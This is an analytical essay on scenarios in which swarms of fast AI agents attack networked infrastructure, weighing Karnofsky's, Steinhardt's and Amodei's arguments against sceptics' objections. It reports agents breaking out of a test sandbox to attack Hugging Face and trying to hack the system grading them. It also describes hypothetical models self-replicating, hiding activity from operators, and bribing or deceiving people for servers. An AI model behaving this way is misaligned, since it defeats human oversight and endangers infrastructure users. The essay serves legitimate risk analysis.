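# Thought experiments about many fast AI agents attacking networked infrastructure

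## The scenario, its parts and the arguments built on it

Writers on AI risk and computer security have imagined a very large number of AI systems attacking the world's computer networks at once. Versions of this thought experiment have circulated since the early 2020s. People began to dispute it publicly in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that such a large group of AI systems might soon be able to take over the internet.

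In the simplest version of the scenario, given here only as an illustration, a million skilled hackers all begin attacking power companies, banks and water utilities on the same morning. They never sleep, they work five times faster than people, and whatever one of them learns, the others soon know. The question is how much damage they would do.

The scenario's numbers come from Steinhardt (2023), *What will GPT 2030 look like*, which extrapolated from existing trends to a language model of the year 2030. The computing power used to train such a model could afterwards run 1.8 million copies of it at five times human speed, so each copy would do a year's work in 2.4 months. Steinhardt was uncertain about the total work and gave a range of 400,000 to 10 million human years. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, had imagined something larger, a population of highly skilled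 humans on another planet, about the size of our own population, trying to bring down civilisation using only an internet connection. Karnofsky estimated that several hundred million copies could run for a year each. Steinhardt thought this too high and favoured a figure closer to 18 million.

### The vocabulary

An *AI agent* is an AI model that carries out a task by taking many steps itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (Ptacek, 2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, sends agents through a program's source code to find and write up security flaws. A *copy* is one running instance of a model, so a hundred copies of Anthropic's Claude can search a hundred programs for flaws on the same night. A *swarm* is a large number of agents that act at the same time and share information or goals. A *zero-day* is a software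 flaw unknown to those who could fix it; Carlini's agents found one in Ghost, a popular publishing system.

An *open-weight model* is a model whose files anyone can download and run on their own hardware. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen attackers switch to freely available models after Claude's safeguards hindered them. A *worm* is a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help. Sabin gives the example of a worm that researchers at Calif built with the help of AI models. It could hijack an account on the messaging service WeChat and spread to the victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything.

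A *botnet* is a network of hijacked devices under remote control, such as thousands of home routers that flood a single website with traffic on command. Some people now use the word more loosely. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a botnet as a network of AI bots linked together with malware. Hijacked routers cost whoever controls them almost nothing to run, but every agent in a swarm needs a model and computing power for as long as it works.

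The distinction between *information technology* (IT) and *operational technology* (OT) matters for physical damage. IT means the computers and networks that store and move data, and OT means the computers that control physical equipment. At an electricity company, the billing database is IT and the controller that opens a breaker is OT.

### What each version has to fix

A complete description of the scenario specifies how many agents there are, how fast and skilled they are, who or what directs them, what they attack, and what would count as success. Descriptions often omit some of these details, which can hide very large differences between versions of the scenario.

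How long an attack takes depends partly on the number and speed of the agents. The *speed multiplier* is how many times faster an agent does a piece of work than a skilled human, and the *workload* is the hours of skilled human labour that an attack would need. *Modelling large scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems*, a report from a 2023 research fellowship, puts the workload of a major state-backed operation at 10,000 hours or more. It then describes AI agents that hide this work among the tasks their overseers gave them. A hundred agents at five times human speed, with one action in a hundred going to the attack, would need about twelve weeks. A thousand agents at a thousand times human speed, with one action in ten going to the attack, would need six minutes, provided the work divides perfectly among them. The phrase "many fast AI agents" covers both groups, but defenders would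 have far more time to respond to the first.

Skill is harder to specify than either. Karnofsky assumes agents as able as unusually well-paid human professionals. The fellowship report assumes a human-like range of abilities, arguing that an attacker who must keep outwitting human defenders needs something close to human intelligence. Steinhardt recommends thinking of a "sped-up worker" instead of a "sped-up human", because a model may be superhuman at reading code and poor at tasks any junior office worker can do. This unevenness matters for attacks, which have many different stages and can fail at any one where the agents are weak.

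*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, distinguishes AI that attacks at a human attacker's direction from AI that starts attacking without one. The second kind would be a case of *misalignment*, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Real cases can fall between the two. When agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI startup Hugging Face in July 2026, humans had set the task but nobody had asked for the break-in.

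The usual targets are what governments call critical infrastructure. In *SoK*, a survey of AI and infrastructure security, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) define this as systems whose disruption would significantly affect public safety, economic stability, national security or essential services, and they list energy, water, transport, communications, healthcare and finance. But a swarm need not attack each of these to disrupt them all. Ortutay recalls that in 2024 a faulty software update from a single security firm grounded flights, disrupted hospitals and knocked out some financial companies around the world. The incident shows how many organisations depend on the same few suppliers, but it was an accident, so it is not evidence that attackers could do the same on purpose.

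Success is the setting that people most often leave vague. The Russian state hackers who got into the software company SolarWinds in 2019 wanted to read American government email, and they succeeded by going unnoticed for months. Someone who wants to black out a city has to get from IT into OT and do something that will be noticed. "Taking over the internet" could mean either of these or neither. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that the useful question is what "take over" means operationally, and this seems right. Until somebody answers it, two people can disagree about the scenario while picturing different events.

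### The argument, premise by premise

With the settings filled in, the argument for catastrophe needs roughly six premises:

1. A population of AI agents can exist that is large, fast and skilled enough to matter.
2. Numbers and speed produce break-ins, including into systems that have so far held out.
3. The agents act together.
4. The agents can keep running, with computing power that nobody manages to cut off.
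5. Break-ins cause serious physical or economic harm.
6. Defenders cannot keep up, even with AI agents of their own.

If all six hold, such a population could do serious and lasting damage to the infrastructure that modern societies depend on. The dispute is over which of the six hold.

People who sound opposed often agree on most of the premises. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, argues that AI agents already rival and sometimes surpass elite human hackers, and few of the sceptics Sabin interviewed would dispute the general trend. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, doubts premise 4. Companies that sell access to models can watch for attacks and cut the attackers off, and attackers who use open-weight models instead must pay for their own computing. Lee calls this "a clear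 leash we've never had on a botnet". Researchers can also test parts of premise 4 separately. RepliBench, a benchmark built by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), checks whether an agent can get hold of its own model files, install itself on new machines, and acquire money or computing power.

A scenario can be unlikely as a whole even if each of its steps is likely. If an argument has six independent premises and each is 80 per cent likely, the chance that all six are true is about 26 per cent. Independence is a poor assumption here, because agents skilled enough to break into well-defended systems would probably also be better at finding computers to run on, which makes the combined probability higher.

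The sceptic's case is weaker, though, against more modest conclusions. A criminal gang that runs agents against thousands of separate businesses doesn't need the agents to coordinate, and it pays for computing out of the proceeds, so the argument no longer needs premise 3, and premise 4 is easy to meet. Refuting a takeover of the entire internet also doesn't refute claims of lesser damage. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could cause many billions of dollars in damage today, since they would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers.

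### What people use the scenario for

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) defines an AI threat model as "a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe". Bales's own model concerns many AI harms that make one another worse. Bales splits it into three claims and examines each in turn. A writer can argue for a claim about the future or assume it. A threat model that rests on an assumed claim is conditional, because it gives the risk only if the future turns out that way. Karnofsky's scenario is openly conditional. Karnofsky sets aside why AI systems would attack anyone, assumes that they coordinate to overthrow humanity, and considers what would happen next.

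Bales argues only that catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve further work, not that it will happen. Bales compares this to the way NASA engineers study how a mission might fail without first proving that it will. For the same reason, Bales deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI helps defenders more than attackers. That is reasonable when mapping what could go wrong, but an argument for a firmer conclusion about swarms has to consider this possibility, because it is premise 6.

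An author might use the scenario for at least four purposes, and how firm the conclusion has to be depends on the purpose.

One use of the scenario is to show that something is *possible*. This is Karnofsky's purpose, and it requires only a coherent story with no impossible step. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel complained to Sabin that people can "invent and assert an endless amount of science-fiction plots" if they never have to show how the concept becomes reality. This objection doesn't refute Karnofsky, because an argument for possibility may stipulate its starting point. But possibility alone doesn't support Karnofsky's further claim that anyone who accepts the conclusion should already be worried. That requires a premise about how likely or how grave the event is, and Karnofsky's is that hardly anything else on Earth could end civilisation if it "tried". The argument is also open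 to the fellowship report's warning that scenarios with too many details left open may describe events that are unlikely to occur.

The scenario can also *expose a hidden assumption*, which may be its best use for working security people. Ptacek, who worked for fifteen years finding and exploiting software flaws, argues that computer systems were protected partly by good engineering and partly by "a scarcity of elite attention", because the best attackers went after web browsers and phones and ignored hospital printers. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the same point in economic terms in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*: defenders have assumed that nobody can afford a tailored attack on every target. Thapa and colleagues add that infrastructure operators have counted on decisions being made at a human pace.

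Some invented figures show why the assumption matters. Suppose a small clinic is worth $5,000 to an extortionist. A human expert whose time costs $3,000 per attempt, and who succeeds half the time, would lose $500 per attempt on average and so would choose another target. An agent that is a much worse hacker, succeeding once in a hundred attempts at $10 each, would make $40 per attempt on average, and its owner could use it against every clinic in the country. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that agents need not be experts to be effective attackers, at least when the attacker wants profit from many victims and does not care which. This argument requires evidence that existing defences relied on scarce human labour and that this labour is getting cheap, but it does not require a million agents to act together.

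*Forecasting* requires much more. A forecaster should give a date, a probability, evidence about trends, and a description of the event clear enough that everyone can later agree whether it happened. Steinhardt provides most of these, including a target year and ranges around the central estimates. Notch's demand to see the working and Dhamani's request for a definition are both reasonable responses to a forecast.

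Finally, authors use the scenario to *support a policy*. This requires a weaker forecast, because a government may sensibly prepare for an event with a 2 per cent chance if the damage would be vast and the preparation cheap. But the advocate must also show that the measure would work against the version of the scenario in question and be worth its cost. For example, closer monitoring by the companies that sell access to AI models might stop a swarm that runs on their computers, but it would do nothing about criminals running an open-weight model on their own computers.

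Writers can easily move from one use of the scenario to another. In a single passage, Amodei makes a forecast of 6 to 12 months and uses it to argue that companies should slow the pace at which they make their models more capable. Zhuo and colleagues start from a similar scenario, in which cheap agents attack thousands of targets at once, but they recommend that researchers build, under controlled conditions, AI agents that are better at hacking, so that defenders can learn what to expect.

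## The case that many fast agents could overwhelm the internet

Writers who take the scenario seriously mostly start from the fact that training a model takes vastly more computing than running it. A company that has just trained a model therefore has enough machines to run a huge number of copies. In 2022 Karnofsky estimated how many, and in 2023 Steinhardt made a more detailed estimate. Amodei's September 2026 warning starts instead from an actual event, in which a group of agents attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack.

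### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Earlier arguments that AI could defeat humanity usually relied on superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, imagined a system so far beyond human ability that it could hack computers across the world, invent new weapons and out-plan anyone who might stop it. Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that even AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

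To estimate how many there could be, Karnofsky borrowed figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Karnofsky assumed that around 2036 somebody would build a model able to do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Training the model takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations.
2. Running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second.
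3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or roughly 300 million years.

The computing used to train the model could therefore run 300 million copies for a year each. The number that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same machines could run 300 million copies at once. If it took three months, there must have been four times as many machines, which could run about 1.3 billion copies at once.

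Karnofsky writes that several hundred million copies would outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one, and would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The number would probably grow, because copies that do skilled work can earn money to rent more machines, and copies that do research can find ways to run more copies on the machines they have.

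These figures depend heavily on the assumed size of the training run. Running 300 million copies at once would take about 3 × 10^22 operations per second. Steinhardt put the capacity of all the world's computers in 2023 at around 10^22, so Karnofsky's population would have needed three times that capacity. The estimate is for 2036 and could still be right, but it assumes enormous growth in computing.

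Karnofsky expects a large population of AI systems to get around being switched off by finding machines that nobody knows to switch off. Human allies, whom the AI systems had bribed, deceived or threatened, could rent servers in their own names. Copies working inside a company could appear to be earning profits while they used its servers for something else. AI systems might also use security holes to hide their activity from the company that runs them, and later hack into computers around the world until they could disable or control most of everyone else's equipment.

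Another objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, so each could keep the others in check. Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable response to many horror stories, but useless if the AI systems on every side cooperate against people. He is right, but he assumes this cooperation and explains little about how it would work, apart from a footnote suggesting that AI systems could open email accounts and write to each other. His argument still makes it plausible that such a population, if it existed and acted together, could win without being smarter than its opponents.

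### Steinhardt's estimates

Steinhardt began with an existing model, OpenAI's GPT-3. Language models produce text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of a word. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 operations, and producing one token takes 3.5 × 10^11, so the computation used for training could instead produce about 900 billion tokens. Steinhardt assumed that people think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. At that rate, a person would need 3,400 years to think that many tokens.

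Steinhardt then projected this figure to 2030, expecting that year's largest training run to use 10^28 operations, about 33,000 times as many as GPT-3's. The available work grows more slowly than training computation, because bigger models also take more computation to run. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used rule for dividing computation between model size and training data, the best model size grows with the square root of the training computation, so the available work does too, by a factor of about 180. GPT-3 was also four times larger than the rule recommends and so took more computation to run than necessary. Steinhardt therefore multiplied by another four and got 2.5 million years.

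Steinhardt then lowered the factor of 180 to a guess of about 100, because developers may run out of good text to train on. This gave the commonly quoted estimate of 1.8 million human-years of work, although multiplying the rounded numbers gives nearer 1.4 million. The range of 400,000 to 10 million years covers only the middle half of Steinhardt's probability distribution, which leaves about an even chance that the true figure falls outside it.

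The square-root rule also explains why Steinhardt found Karnofsky's population too large. Karnofsky assumed a training run a hundred times bigger, but under this rule a run that size yields only ten times as much work, or 18 million human-years.

The speed estimate is less firm. In April 2023 GPT-4 produced about 370 words a minute, close to Steinhardt's figure for human thought, and the older GPT-3.5 produced about 1,200. Larger models would tend to be slower, but better hardware would make them faster. After more than ten hours with the data, Steinhardt was still very unsure which effect would be larger, and settled on five times human speed, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times. Steinhardt thought speed beyond about five times human would bring diminishing practical benefits.

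A developer could make each copy much faster by spreading it over more chips. Under Steinhardt's rule, giving up a factor of *k* in total output makes each copy *k*² times faster. With *k* equal to 5, a model running at five times human speed would reach 125 times human speed, at five times the cost for each piece of work. The number of copies running at once would fall by a factor of *k*³, from 1.8 million to 14,400. Steinhardt also describes 360,000 agents each doing a year's work in three days, which would take no more total computing than the slower version but 25 times as many machines.

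Because copies of a model are identical, a developer can average what each copy has learned and install the result in all of them, which gives them another advantage over a human workforce. Steinhardt estimated that a million copies learning in parallel at human speed would gain 2,500 years of experience in a day.

Steinhardt expected this labour to be most useful for work that suits a model's skills, needs little slow contact with the outside world, and either breaks into small reliable steps or gives a clear signal of success. Hacking fits this description well because an agent can check a program for one type of flaw at a time, easily tell whether an attack worked, and practise on publicly available code before attacking anyone's system. Steinhardt concluded that such a model could rapidly attack many targets in parallel. The main limit would be autonomy, since Steinhardt expected even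 a model of 2030 to need resetting or outside guidance after doing work that would take a human several days.

### The self-copying attack

In a follow-up essay, Steinhardt imagined a similar model that also had human-level planning, and wrote four vignettes in which it leads to catastrophe. One describes an attack that brings down the world's digital infrastructure.

The scenario begins when a government uses AI to attack a single large target, as North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014. The model runs copies of itself on the computers it breaks into to search for further targets. Those computers differ in power, so its operators have trained it to make smaller versions of itself that fit each one. The operators have set limits to keep the attack on its target, but shrinking the model damages these limits in some copies, which start copying themselves everywhere. These copies soon outnumber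 the ones that stay on target. They infect a large share of the world's computers and phones, and find new ways in whenever people try to rebuild.

The vignette is useful because nobody in it wants to destroy the internet. The government wants to hurt one target, and the rest follows from a copying error and a process much like natural selection. Steinhardt's ending, in which humanity is permanently locked out of all digital devices, is harder to accept because it requires the attacking model to break into every new device forever, however well people design it.

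In another of Steinhardt's vignettes, a user asks a model to collect facts about physics and leaves it running for weeks. Gathering information becomes its overriding aim, so it breaks into other machines to run more copies of itself. It then disrupts power grids, communication networks and defence systems to keep people from stopping it. Steinhardt assumes only thousands of copies here, because the biggest data centres have too many safeguards for the model to take over unnoticed. Even 2,600 copies could do 50 years of thinking in a week.

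Steinhardt gave each of the four vignettes between a 3 and a 20 per cent chance that "something like it" would be *possible*, assuming that a model this capable exists. The chance of it happening would be lower, because a model would also have to attempt it and succeed. Steinhardt considered the runaway cyberattack one of the two most plausible vignettes, but the hacking turned out to be harder than expected. For instance, engineers Steinhardt consulted thought that hijacked consumer machines would run a large model about a thousand times less efficiently than specialised hardware.

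The writer Gwern had already told a similar story as fiction in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), known to many readers as "Clippy". A model in training reads a text about an evil AI called Clippy and begins to suspect that it is Clippy. It copies itself to an outside server, steals cryptocurrency to pay for computing, and uses a single software flaw to take over a billion devices. People respond by shutting down large parts of the internet, which causes an instant global recession and hurts them more than it hurts Clippy. Gwern wrote the story to stretch the reader's imagination, using only effects that researchers already knew about. It raises the possibility that an emergency shutdown would itself do much of the damage, though it is not evidence that the events are likely.

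### The old assumptions in 2026

AI models have become skilled sooner than either writer's dates suggested. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models did most of the programming at the big AI companies, although four years earlier they could barely write a sensible line of code. Sabin reports that in early September researchers at Google and Anthropic described several cases of state-backed and criminal hackers using swarms to automate attacks.

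AI agents have also now been observed coordinating, which earlier arguments had assumed they could do. Karnofsky had imagined AI systems emailing each other. In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*.

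The scenario with millions of copies remains untested. Karnofsky and Steinhardt calculated how many copies a developer could run if it used all its training machines to run them. An escaped model would have only the machines it could take or rent. Steinhardt's vignette gave such a model thousands of copies. The Hugging Face swarm was nearly that large, but it had the advantage of running on OpenAI's computers.

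### Amodei's warning

Amodei was thinking about very large numbers of AI systems before September. Quartz counted twelve uses of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in an earlier essay, where it stood for millions of perfectly coordinated systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate. *We Must Pace the Frontier* makes a narrower argument and does not need systems like these. It goes as follows:

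1. In the Hugging Face incident, a swarm attacked targets unrelated to its task, its members sacrificed themselves for the group, and it tried to hack the system that was grading it.
2. A swarm with "a similar level of *misalignment*" but greater capabilities could have caused catastrophic damage.
3. AI capabilities are improving at an accelerating rate, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI.
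4. So within a year, and perhaps within six months, a swarm of this kind "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" by means of a persistent botnet.

Amodei adds that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. The wording is more cautious than many headlines suggested, because Amodei presents this as a worry about what a swarm could do rather than a prediction. The essay appeared on 12 September 2026, so the period it describes runs from March to September 2027.

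This argument improves on the older ones in an important way because it draws on a real case. Karnofsky asked readers to assume, without giving a reason, that AI systems would turn on people together. Amodei can point to agents that ignored the limits of their task and worked as a group, which anyone who found Karnofsky's assumption silly in 2022 now has to explain.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, in which the swarm becomes more capable but stays equally misaligned. As a prediction, this would need support, because the next generation of models might be better or worse behaved. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This is evidence that the problem is widespread, but not that it will stay the same as models improve. The step makes more sense as a warning about what will happen if safety work fails to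 keep up, and the rest of the essay treats it that way.

### What Amodei asked for, and who agreed

If the danger comes from AI capability growing faster than safety, slowing capability gives safety work time to catch up. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and proposes three measures. Each leading AI company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of these agreements would be legally difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

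Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators but, as Franzen points out, not to pausing development or slowing its own training runs. The plan suits Amodei's version of the scenario, in which the swarm comes from a leading company's own models, but it fits the timetable badly. Although evaluators could start work within months, new laws and an international agreement would probably take longer than the 6 to 12 months in the warning.

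Slowing down already had support inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that Amodei signed the statement and Anthropic endorsed it.

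Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the heads of rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to bring in independent evaluators as well. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

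These endorsements support the forecast less than they seem to. Altman and Hassabis agreed with the policy, but neither mentioned a botnet or a date. Musk's agreement was more general, and TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026) shows that he went on to recall a 2014 post comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Some security specialists, whose opinion matters more on this question, agreed in part. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told Sabin that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption, which falls well short of overwhelming the whole internet.

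Others questioned the motive. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and said the proposal would otherwise look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. These are good reasons to want somebody other than Anthropic to write the rules, but they don't bear on whether a swarm could take over the internet.

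Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Meanwhile, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve later ones. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and adds that Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

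Several people who share Amodei's fears thought this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself in earnest. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, far less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is much closer, although the real delay would be shorter if researchers used the time for other work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that even this would not be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland thinks that would probably require an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter.

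### What the warning leaves out

Sabin observed that Amodei gave few specifics about how the takeover would happen. The essay doesn't define "taking over the entire internet". It also gives no calculation for the figure of hundreds of billions of dollars, and no measurement or trend to support a timeline of 6 to 12 months rather than, say, three years.

The forecast also leaves out what the swarm would run on. Most devices in an ordinary botnet are too weak to run even one copy of a leading model, so the agents would need to keep control of much more powerful machines. It leaves out defenders too, although they would also have better AI in 6 to 12 months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how agents behave when doing ordinary work.

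Someone who accepts the warning can use the older arguments to fill part of the gap. The Hugging Face swarm did not have to find computers, because OpenAI was already running it, and Steinhardt's estimates suggest that a leading company could run a far larger one. A more capable swarm could therefore begin its attack from its developer's data centre. Making the botnet *persistent* is harder, because the company can switch off its machines as soon as it notices. The agents would first have to move to computers that nobody was watching.

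## The case that the scenarios overstate the danger

Security specialists immediately noticed gaps in Amodei's warning. Brenner (2026), in *AI Security Risks*, quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the scenario "a thought experiment masquerading as an evidence-based warning". Most of the critics accept that AI agents make attacks faster and cheaper, but doubt that this leads to anything like the loss of the internet.

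### What "taking over the internet" would mean

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately managed networks, which use different equipment, software and security products. Numa Dhamani of iVerify told Sabin that taking over all of it would therefore be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents. A flaw in one manufacturer's routers usually doesn't help an attacker break into another's.

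The variety of computer systems has long frustrated attackers. George Smith's 1998 article *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, explained why people who tried to turn computer viruses into weapons mostly failed. Even an expert could not anticipate all the different systems a virus would meet, and viruses contained so many errors that some barely worked.

An AI agent could do better, because it can examine each machine and look for a new way in. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, who was troubled by the idea of a worm that improvises. But the agent would still have to do extra work for every unfamiliar system, so Dhamani's point about expense still holds.

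Dhamani's question about what "take over" means has at least three possible answers:

- infecting most of the world's connected devices
- being able to knock any chosen service offline
- keeping hold of a large number of devices while people try to remove the intruder

Ordinary botnets such as Mirai have infected only a small share of the world's connected devices. Mirai, a program that hijacked such devices in 2016, infected more than 65,000 on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak, according to *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In March 2026 American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had together infected over 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and home routers. That was less than 0.03 per cent of the more than ten billion connected devices in the world.

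If taking over the internet means infecting most devices, nobody has come close. If it means knocking chosen websites offline, criminals have been able to do that to many sites for years with ordinary botnets. By "persistent", Amodei seems to mean that the agents would keep control of their devices while people tried to remove them. The police operation is evidence against this, although the botnets had grown very large before it happened.

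The older phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" had the same problem. Straub (2021) noted that it had no clear meaning, although it was an important part of public debate, and so separated three aspects of the 1941 attack and assessed cyber threats against each. Doing the same for "taking over the internet" would make the forecast much easier to test.

### The missing steps

Like Greg Notch of Expel, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, objected that the scenarios leave out steps. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), he described a kind of "magical thinking" in which AI can hack everything, so it can control everything, so it will kill everyone, though each of these inferences needs an argument.

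Martin was more specific. He said that Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, how their botnet would survive or how it would escape law enforcement. As Brenner reports, Martin thought the scenario assumed the absence or failure of three decades of security controls. These include:

- dividing networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest
- monitoring, and protective software on individual machines
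- filtering out floods of hostile traffic
- teams that respond to break-ins
- joint operations against botnets

All of these controls fail sometimes, but a takeover of the entire internet would require them to fail almost everywhere and to keep failing after defenders knew about the attack.

A month later, Anthropic supplied some of the missing steps by publishing experiments with medium-sized models of up to 30 billion parameters. Geo News reports that these models could already do many of the individual tasks needed to copy themselves to new machines, but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. In the experiments, models also replicated across a simplified test network. Anthropic suggested that such models could pool the computing power of cheap hijacked devices, leaving defenders with no central point to shut off. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they might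 be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026.

This partly answers John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who had told Ortutay in September that the fear of a takeover would feel more realistic if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. He also doubted that today's smartest models could find enough hardware outside data centres. A smaller model avoids that problem but is less capable.

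Martin said that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". He was right that the experiments fall far short of a takeover, because spreading across a simplified test network is much easier than surviving the controls on his list. Spreading also doesn't by itself cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But Notch's objection is weaker than it was in September, because experiments now support at least the early part of the story. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought it reasonable to consider the possibility, but warned against treating it as a prediction. She said nobody yet knows how likely it is: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed."

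### Was the Hugging Face attack just negligence?

Amodei's main evidence was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for testing software. Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". Misra said the sandboxes were extremely lax and that no security engineer would have let the system run. The agents communicated with one another because OpenAI's training had rewarded them for it.

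Guerrero-Saade likewise called the incident an example of negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue. He sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so he was criticising a company he advises.

If Misra and Guerrero-Saade are right, the incident is poor evidence of what agents could do against good security. Companies also have familiar ways to guard against such incidents. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US government's cybersecurity agency, told Johnson that they can monitor their agents, limit their permissions and watch for unusual behaviour.

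Amodei expected this reply and wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's failure. Some evidence supports him. Johnson names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies whose agents had hacked their way onto the open internet in recent months. Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, reports that Anthropic blamed its own incidents on misalignment as well as security faults. Outside investigators attributed a May attack on RubyGems, a library of shared software, to OpenAI's agents, although RubyGems had not confirmed this by mid-September.

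The negligence was also serious. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the models OpenAI was training had access for months to what was in effect a shared message board, and that OpenAI noticed only after the attack on Hugging Face. If a leading AI company can miss this for months, a better sandbox may not be enough unless somebody also watches what happens inside it.

Misra's explanation is compatible with Amodei's, because an AI system can become misaligned through training that rewards the wrong thing. OpenAI may have rewarded its agents for communicating, but nobody there wanted them to organise a break-in. So even if the agents did what they were trained to do, they were still misaligned.

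The two sides mainly disagree about whether ordinary security measures can contain such agents. The negligence reading gives good reason to think better security would have prevented this particular attack. It gives less reason to expect companies to adopt that security. Hartman admits that the controls somewhat reduce capability and speed, and AI companies compete on both.

### Thirty years of "electronic Pearl Harbor"

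Sceptics can also point out that people have been predicting a catastrophic cyberattack for three decades. Ronald Gove of the defence contractor SAIC said "I believe we are facing an electronic Pearl Harbor" in a 1995 *Computerworld* article recorded in an Elon University database. He added that anyone with a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience could do a lot of damage. Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf* traces the phrase through later speeches. John Deutch, the director of the CIA, used it in June 1996. A month later Jamie Gorelick, the deputy attorney general, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States *would* suffer a cyber equivalent of Pearl Harbor at some point. In 2012 Leon Panetta, the defence secretary, said that such an attack would "paralyze and shock the nation", as The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'* reports.

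Some of the predictions were more detailed. Lawson (2011), in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, collected several of them:

- In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler said that terrorists or hostile states could shut down the whole American banking system from abroad. Toffler quoted a former intelligence official who claimed to need only $1 million and 20 people to "shut down America".
- In 2010 Richard Clarke and Robert Knake described a cyberattack that destroys or seriously disrupts all American infrastructure in fifteen minutes and kills thousands of people.
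- After a wave of cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007, the speaker of its parliament compared them to a nuclear explosion.

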